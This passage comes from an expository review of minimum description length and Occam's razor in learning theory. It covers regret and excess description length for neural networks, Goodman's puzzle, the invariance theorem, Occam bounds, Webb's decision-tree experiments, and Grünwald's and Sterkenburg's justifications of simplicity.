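| Information in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Information in the activations, average over layers | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Weights and activations combined | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The regret has the highest correlation in every column, but it is only slightly better than the next best measure at ranking networks by their gap in loss. The figures for the other measures come from an earlier paper by Kawaguchi and colleagues that used the same settings. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result for the weights to the difficulty of estimating information in so many dimensions, so that result may be weak evidence about the true amount of information.

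The evidence is also less varied than the number of networks suggests. The networks covered 27 combinations of three depths, three strengths of weight decay and three batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). Each combination was repeated with four random seeds and five subsets of the photographs. The correlations pool all the combinations and leave out networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less.

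Yang and colleagues also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photograph) and found similarly strong correlations. They varied depth, weight decay and dropout (the random switching off of units) separately, but again pooled the results. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three had fitted the training data badly because the weight decay was too strong.

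### What the regret measures

When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, their code length under the final network is close to zero. The regret is then nearly the whole prequential code length, which is the total loss on labels that the network had not yet trained on. The generalisation gap in loss is likewise close to the test loss. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for nearly half of the labels came from networks that had already trained on more than half of the images. The correlation therefore shows mainly that settings which predict unseen labels badly with less data also do so with more.

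This is a legitimate way to predict performance, and it needs no separate test set. It works for much the same reason as cross-validation, though, so it is not independent evidence that networks with short descriptions generalise well. Comparing it with the loss on the last block alone would show whether the rest of the code length improves the prediction, but Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

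The regret is also not the length of a message from which someone could rebuild the network, because a receiver needs the full prequential message to repeat the training. Qiu and colleagues point out that subtracting the code length of the data gives only an informal estimate of the information in the model, not a valid code.

Like the PAC-MDL bound, Yang and colleagues' theorem connecting the regret to generalisation guarantees nothing at any sample size. Let N be the number of ways to choose n test examples from the m + n training and test examples. If every test example is wrong, at least one of the N possible test sets consists entirely of mistakes, so a random split produces such a set with a probability of at least 1/N. The theorem rules out a number of test mistakes only if the corresponding probability is below a threshold that is always less than 1/(2N), so it can never rule out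 that every test example is wrong.

Their second theorem, for training methods with random elements, has the same defect. It sets an upper bound on a measure of distance between the training error and the error on the training and test examples combined. This bound is always more than (ln N)/m. Even a network that gets every test example wrong has a distance of at most ln((m + n)/m), which is never greater than (ln N)/m because N is at least ((m + n)/m)^m. The case for the regret therefore depends on the correlations.

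### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, also start from the prequential code length but subtract something different. Their excess description length is

prequential code length − n × test loss of the final model,

where n is now the number of training examples. The regret subtracts the training loss instead, so it counts memorised labels as information in the model. The excess description length counts only what helps on new data.

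The ten coin tosses with eight heads show how regret and excess description length can differ. With the half-a-head rule, the tosses have a prequential code length of 9.26 bits and a regret of 2.01 bits. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, ten new tosses take 7.25 bits on average under the final forecast, so the excess description length is also 2.01 bits. If the coin is fair, ten new tosses take 12.55 bits on average, so the excess description length is −3.29 bits. It is negative because the sample has made the forecasts worse than the initial guess of one half.

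Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess is zero or more if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Each label is encoded by a model that has not yet seen it, so its expected code length is that model's loss on new data, and under this condition the final model's loss is no larger. Random labels give an average excess of zero if the model's test loss stays at the level of guessing. A network that memorises them with great confidence can do worse than guessing on new labels, which makes its excess negative.

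The definitions also reveal a problem with the correlations for the regret. For every network,

regret per example = excess description length per example + generalisation gap in loss.

The correlation between the regret and the gap in loss is therefore between a sum and one of its parts. If the two parts were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation would be 0.71. This does not fully explain the correlation of 0.92 that Yang and colleagues found, but zero is the wrong baseline for judging it.

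The excess description length cannot predict test loss, because we need the test loss to calculate it. Donoway and colleagues propose using it to distinguish teaching a model a new ability from eliciting one it already has. Suppose two language models guess the answers to questions with four options, so each answer takes 2 bits to encode. After training on 10,000 questions, both answer new ones perfectly, but one started answering correctly after five questions and the other after 5,000. Their test scores before and after training are identical, but the excess description length is about 10 bits for the first model and 10,000 bits for the second. The first model probably had the ability already and needed only a few examples to identify the task.

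Donoway and colleagues expect teaching to show a different pattern from eliciting as the training set grows. If a task requires 100 facts and each example covers one of them at random, covering them all takes about 519 examples on average. Until then, further examples can contribute more and more to performance on new questions. A model may also quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" without getting any better at the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

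These predictions come from deliberately simple models of learning, and the experiments are in a separate paper. The measure also depends on the training method. A low learning rate makes each training step smaller, so a model could take thousands of examples to show an ability it already had. Comparisons between models therefore need the same training method, which may still suit one model better than the other.

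### Changing the description length directly

Correlations cannot show whether shortening a network's description would reduce its test error. Researchers can test this by changing the training objective or by compressing a trained network.

Forcing a language model to have a short description can make its predictions much worse. In the 2023 experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, restricting what training could change raised the loss on held-out text from 4.35 to 10.53 bits per token. The restricted network had a much shorter description, but it could no longer represent most of the regularities in the text. A two-part code would favour the unrestricted network, because with billions of tokens to encode, an extra 6 bits per token would far exceed the 4 billion bits needed to store all 124 million weights at 32 bits each.

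Moderate compression can remove memorised details before it damages general rules. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two types of number sequence, one generated by short arithmetic expressions and the other made of the same numbers in random order. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much sooner on the random sequences than on the regular ones. This fits the idea that a rule takes fewer bits to store than a list of unrelated facts, although the test measured accuracy on the training sequences, not on new ones.

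The clearest evidence for an MDL objective comes from artificial languages with exact rules. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan and colleagues minimised the combined code length of a small network and its training data. One task used strings in which a block of one symbol is followed by an equally long block of another. The networks often reached 100% accuracy, and they were small enough for the researchers to work out how they counted.

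Ordinary weight penalties do not measure description length well, which may explain why they give different results. Suppose a code writes each weight as a fraction and uses the simple integer code for both parts. A weight of 100 then takes 16 bits and a weight of 0.37 takes 28, but a penalty on squared weights is about 73,000 times larger for 100 than for 0.37. If an exact counting rule needs a few large round weights, such a penalty pushes the network away from the rule, even though its description is short.

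In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy and colleagues started some networks from weights that solved the task perfectly. Training with standard penalties or none moved the networks away from these solutions, whereas the MDL objective favoured the perfect solutions over approximate ones.

These tasks have a short, exact rule, and the networks are small enough that one can search for it. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, however, training a transformer from random weights did not find the short and accurate solution that their objective favoured.

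## Why should length in a chosen code say anything about the world?

A prefix code can give any hypothesis a one-bit codeword. Putting a 0 in front of every codeword in an existing code frees the codeword 1 for a favourite hypothesis. The result is still a prefix code, and every other hypothesis needs only one bit more than before. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the user can therefore decide which one MDL selects by choosing the code.

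Avoiding such contrived codes does not remove the problem. Suppose the first 1,000 tosses of a coin are all tails, written as 0. Define two new symbols, where a means 0 up to toss 1,000 and 1 afterwards, and b means the reverse. In a language with the symbols 0 and 1, "always 0" is shorter than "always a", which has to be written as "0 up to toss 1,000, then 1". The order reverses in a language with the symbols a and b, where "always 0" becomes "a up to toss 1,000, then b". Both rules fit every toss so far, but they predict opposite results for the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with invented colour words.

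### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out, because general-purpose programming languages can imitate each other. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in language U. An interpreter for another language V is a program in U that reads programs written in V and runs them. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so

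K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the interpreter. Swapping the languages gives a similar limit in the other direction. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant, however long the data are. This is the invariance theorem.

The theorem puts no limit on the constant. For any string x, we can construct a general-purpose language in which the program 1 prints x and every other program is a 0 followed by an ordinary program. If the shortest ordinary program for x has a million bits, the shortest program in the new language is 999,999 bits shorter. Every finite data set therefore has a one-bit description in some language. The theorem helps only if the language stays fixed while the data grow.

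Even a small constant can leave the choice between hypotheses open. Translating between the two coin languages takes only a short instruction to swap the symbols after toss 1,000. But "always 0" and "always a" differ in length by about as much as that instruction, and both fit the tosses so far perfectly, so the theorem allows either one to be shorter. Toss 1,001 will rule out one of them, but the same problem then arises with a language that swaps the symbols after toss 1,001.

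Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, report a further difficulty that Neth raised in 2023. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so practical predictions have to rely on computable approximations, but the defence against language dependence requires Kolmogorov complexity itself.

### A valid guarantee for a perverse code

The proof of the Occam bound requires only the Kraft inequality and a code fixed before the data arrive, so the bound holds even for absurd codes. For example, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) numbers all possible classification rules in order and considers only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the sample size. For m = 7 the number has about 2.3 million binary digits, so the program for that rule is roughly that long. With 10,000 examples there are only 1,229 such primes, so 11 bits are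 enough to name each rule. With probability at least 95%, any of these rules that classifies all 10,000 examples correctly has a true error of at most 0.11%. A rule with an 11-bit name in any other code gets the same guarantee.

The bound would be the same if we drew 1,229 programs at random from all those a million bits long and printed the list before collecting any data. By the counting argument, almost none of these programs would have a much shorter description in an ordinary language, so this example avoids the objection that "rule number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short description.

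The guarantee comes from committing in advance to a small number of hypotheses. Allowing only hypotheses with short names does this because there are few short strings, but any other small list would work too. In 1978, Judea Pearl derived several results connecting simplicity with credibility, then pointed out that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results (recounted in Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*).

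The perverse code is still useless in practice. If the labels are like fair coin tosses and unrelated to the code's rules, the chance that any of the 1,229 rules fits all 10,000 labels is below 2^(−9989). The bound limits how misleading a small training error can be, but whether any rule with a short name has a small training error depends on the world.

### Larger trees that predict better

The criticism also became experimental in the 1990s. In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Webb used decision trees to test the claim that when two classifiers give the same answers on the training data, the simpler one will usually do better on new data. A decision tree classifies an object according to the answers to a series of questions about it.

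Webb's procedure starts with a tree learned by the standard program C4.5 and looks for regions that contain no training objects. In one illustration, the tree tests only whether measurement A is above 5. The three training objects with A at most 5 are all positive, so the tree labels that region positive. The five objects with measurement B above 5 are all negative, and they all have A above 5. No training object has both A at most 5 and B above 5, but the evidence from similar objects favours a negative label there. Webb's procedure adds a test on B and relabels that region negative. The larger tree gives the same answer as the original for every training object.

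Webb applied this procedure to 13 data sets, most of them medical, and randomly split each into training and test data 100 times. The procedure typically increased the size of the trees by about half. Webb tested it on trees with and without C4.5's simplification step, which gave 26 comparisons. Accuracy on the test data rose significantly in 15 comparisons and fell significantly in two. The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, and both losses were about 0.05 points.

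Pedro Domingos argued in 1999 that people may reasonably prefer simple models because they are easier to understand, but that simplicity does not in general make a model more accurate. In a later paper, *Beyond Occam's Razor*, he argued that complexity penalties give poor results because they do not account for how a learner searches. Suppose a learner could choose among a million rules but tries only 1,000, picked without looking at the labels. Naming one of the million takes about 20 bits, but the learner has had only 1,000 chances to fit the data by luck, which justifies a penalty of about 10 bits.

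Other experiments favour small trees. *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* sampled many trees that fit the same training data and found that smaller ones tended to be more accurate in most domains. This is compatible with Webb's result, because most of the larger trees that fit a data set contain arbitrary extra questions, whereas Webb's procedure added questions for which the data provided some evidence. Webb also describes mixed evidence from artificial tasks. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1994 that the simplest trees that fitted the data were less accurate than slightly more complex ones. Murphy showed a year later that a preference for simple or complex trees worked well when it matched the complexity of the true rule.

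Webb's result counts against measuring a tree by its number of questions, but it does not show that better trees need long descriptions. Once the receiver has used the original tree to decode the training labels, they can run Webb's procedure themselves. The sender needs only a few extra bits to request this, whereas writing out the larger tree would take about 50% more bits. However, a statistician would need to know that the procedure was worth including in the code, and Webb derived it from the assumption that similar objects tend to belong to the same class.

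### Does learnability justify Occam's razor?

In 1987, Blumer and colleagues published a theorem under the title "Occam's Razor" that many textbooks still repeat. Suppose the true rule has a description of ℓ bits. An Occam algorithm is a reasonably fast method that, given m examples, always finds a rule that fits them all and has at most

ℓ^c · m^α bits, with c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1.

The rule need not be the shortest one, which is often too hard to find. But because α is below one, the number of bits allowed per example shrinks as the sample grows, and so does the Occam bound. If ℓ is 100, c is 1 and α is ½, the rule can be up to 100,000 bits long for a million examples, and its true error is then very likely to be below about 7%.

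In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann argues that this theorem gives no reason to think simpler rules are more likely to be accurate. The proof depends on how many rules the algorithm considers, so Herrmann proves a similar theorem for an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers equally many of the most complex rules. Either algorithm can succeed only if some rule on its restricted list fits the data. Herrmann claims that Occam algorithms tacitly rely on the rules in the full set being similar enough that almost any selection includes a good one.

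Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Occam algorithms do not need this assumption. The permitted length is never less than ℓ, so the list always includes the true rule. A learner who doesn't know ℓ can begin with the shortest rules and keep raising the limit until one fits. An anti-Occam learner cannot begin with the most complex rule, because there is no longest description. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* calls this objection unfair, since anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined once we fix a language, and Occam algorithms depend on the language too.

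The reply shows the value of searching in a fixed order that eventually reaches every rule, but not that the order has to follow simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other whole-number property with a lowest value could set the order. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make simple rules more credible, and they defend Occam algorithms only as a practical method for someone who knows little about the problem. In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse, showing that for many sets of rules an Occam algorithm exists whenever any fast learning method does. Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not count this as a justification either, because the Occam algorithm may be no better than the other method.

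The language also affects how hard the search is. Finding a rule made of three "and" clauses joined by "or" can be as hard as colouring a map-like network with three colours, for which nobody knows a fast method. There is a fast method for finding an equivalent rule made of "or" clauses joined by "and", though that rule may be longer.

### Betting on luck

In the 2004 tutorial, Grünwald answers Webb and Domingos by name and divides the criticism into two charges, that Occam's razor is arbitrary and that it is false. On the first charge, Grünwald accepts in *Lucky Ockham*, a talk for philosophers, that a user can make any single hypothesis simple by changing the code. But no sensible code makes the whole set of second-degree polynomials simpler than the set of first-degree ones. Refined MDL measures the complexity of such sets with COMP, which does not depend on how we describe the hypotheses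 in them.

COMP doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle, however. A model that treats a and b, instead of 0 and 1, as the outcomes of a biased coin has exactly the same COMP as the ordinary coin model, because replacing one pair of symbols with the other only relabels the data sets. After 1,000 zeros, both models also fit perfectly, so their stochastic complexities are equal, yet they make opposite forecasts. MDL can't choose between them, so a statistician who considers only the ordinary model has made that choice before using MDL.

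Grünwald replies to the charge that Occam's razor is false by saying that MDL is a strategy, not a claim that simple models are likely to be true. He argues that a strategy can be clever or stupid, but not false. Choosing a simple model for a small sample can be clever even when the truth is complex. In the earlier example, the true mean was 0.1, but fixing the mean at zero in the model gave better predictions for the first 100 measurements.

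Grünwald describes the choice of code as a bet on being lucky. Suppose there are 2^20 hypotheses, so equal-length names take 20 bits. The user can single out 1,024 of them, use one bit to state whether a hypothesis is in this group, and then name it. Hypotheses in the group then take 11 bits and the others take 21. If a favoured hypothesis predicts well, the user saves nine bits. Otherwise, the user needs one extra bit. The bounds hold in both cases. As with the luckiness functions of Grünwald and Roos, the bet need not express a belief.

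This explains why it is reasonable to favour some small group of hypotheses, but not which one. A bet on 1,024 hypotheses chosen at random has the same odds in bits and would almost certainly lose. Grünwald accepts that the choice of group is partly subjective. He rejects the view that the right prior could make these methods fully objective, in part because models with infinite COMP force the user to favour some parameter values.

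Rissanen went further and rejected the idea of a true model. He saw a model as a way to describe regularities in data, so the statistician should ask how much regularity it captures, not whether it is correct. This answers the complaint that MDL assumes a simple world. But a regularity in past data helps with prediction only if it continues, and the theorems that limit error on new data, such as Barron and Cover's, assume that some distribution generates the observations. Without that assumption, the regret guarantees still hold, but they compare a code only with the hypotheses the statistician chose to include.

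### Simplicity as a means to an end

Sterkenburg gives a different justification, which starts from the guarantees we want and asks what we must do to get them. The argument uses the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. For a set with VC dimension d, the gap between training error and true error is at most about

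√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

times a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the set at once. If d is infinite, no such guarantee exists for all data sources. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to restrict the set.

VC dimension, like COMP, measures a whole set and does not depend on how we name its members. It can also differ from the number of parameters. The sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because a suitable α can separate arbitrarily many points in any way we like. Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory supports a preference for simple sets but gives no general reason to prefer simple individual hypotheses.

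The guarantee is that the chosen classifier will be nearly as good as the best one in the set. Even the best one may be poor, so we need prior knowledge to choose a set that contains a good classifier. This makes the argument less useful when we know too little to choose a small set.

A 2025 sequel by Sterkenburg, also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, therefore considers large sets divided into a sequence of smaller ones. The learner minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smaller set. Suppose there are 100 nested sets with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The table compares the guarantees for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, omitting a shared constant factor.

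| Smallest set containing the best classifier | Guarantee without a penalty | Guarantee with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.101 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.104 |

As in Grünwald's bet, the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. But Sterkenburg points out that this is little comfort to an unlucky learner who already found 0.101 too weak. The penalty also helps the learner recognise bad luck. If the selected classifier comes from an early set, its training error is a reliable guide to its true error. If it comes from a late set or has a large training error, the sequence was probably a poor match for the problem, and the learner can start again with another. The second attempt needs fresh data, though, because the guarantee covers only sequences chosen before the learner sees the sample.

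The philosopher John Norton argues that talk of simplicity merely stands in for background facts about the subject. Sterkenburg grants that the guarantees are stronger when the sequence matches those facts, but replies that using a penalty is sensible even if the user is unsure that it does. This is a reasonable defence of having some penalty, but it gives much less support to one based on the codeword lengths of individual hypotheses, as in a two-part code. Each set in the sequence then contains a single hypothesis, so all the sets are equally simple and only the user's choice of codewords distinguishes them.

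A preference for simplicity can also slow learning down. Sterkenburg describes work by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022), who compared learning with and without a penalty for complexity when the true rule belongs to either a simple or a complex set. They derived upper limits on the number of examples needed to select the correct set. The penalty lowered the limit when the true rule was in the simple set and raised it when the rule was in the complex one. Sterkenburg cautions that upper limits do not determine how fast either method learns in a particular case. An actual delay of this kind occurred with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where MDL was late to switch to the larger Markov model.

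### Are real data simple?

None of these arguments shows that short descriptions in familiar languages should suit real problems. One reply is that they do in practice. Keinath-Esmail and Louis observe that many practical data sets have structure that allows considerable compression. They also cite experiments in which Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks are strongly biased towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity. This bias is exponential, but the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity, so the two roughly cancel. The resulting preference for simplicity is weaker than always choosing the simplest function that fits.

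The experiments used Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 128 input combinations and 2^128 functions. At most one function in 1,024 has a description at least ten bits shorter than a plain list of its 128 outputs. If a learner sees half of a function's outputs, every method of predicting the other half is right 50% of the time on average over all the functions, because across all of them the two halves are unrelated. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, the networks learned simple functions well but did badly on the vast majority. They infer that networks succeed on real data because the data are simple in a similar sense.

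This inference assumes that we can measure simplicity in a language that suits both the networks and the data. Researchers have to estimate Kolmogorov complexity with a practical compression method, and the invariance theorem does not guarantee that another method would rank functions of this size the same way. The inference also relies on past experience. Simple rules have worked on many earlier problems, but this is a reason to try them on the next problem only if it resembles the earlier ones, and Goodman's puzzle applies to the expectation of resemblance too.

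Keinath-Esmail and Louis leave open why the data that people care about are so simple. In 1996 Webb suggested, as a partial answer, that people design learning tasks and choose measurements they expect to be related to the labels in ways that the available programs can represent. Few researchers would be troubled if their program failed to predict the output of a random number generator, and few would include such a task in a collection of test problems. Simple rules may therefore succeed on those collections partly because of how people choose the problems.
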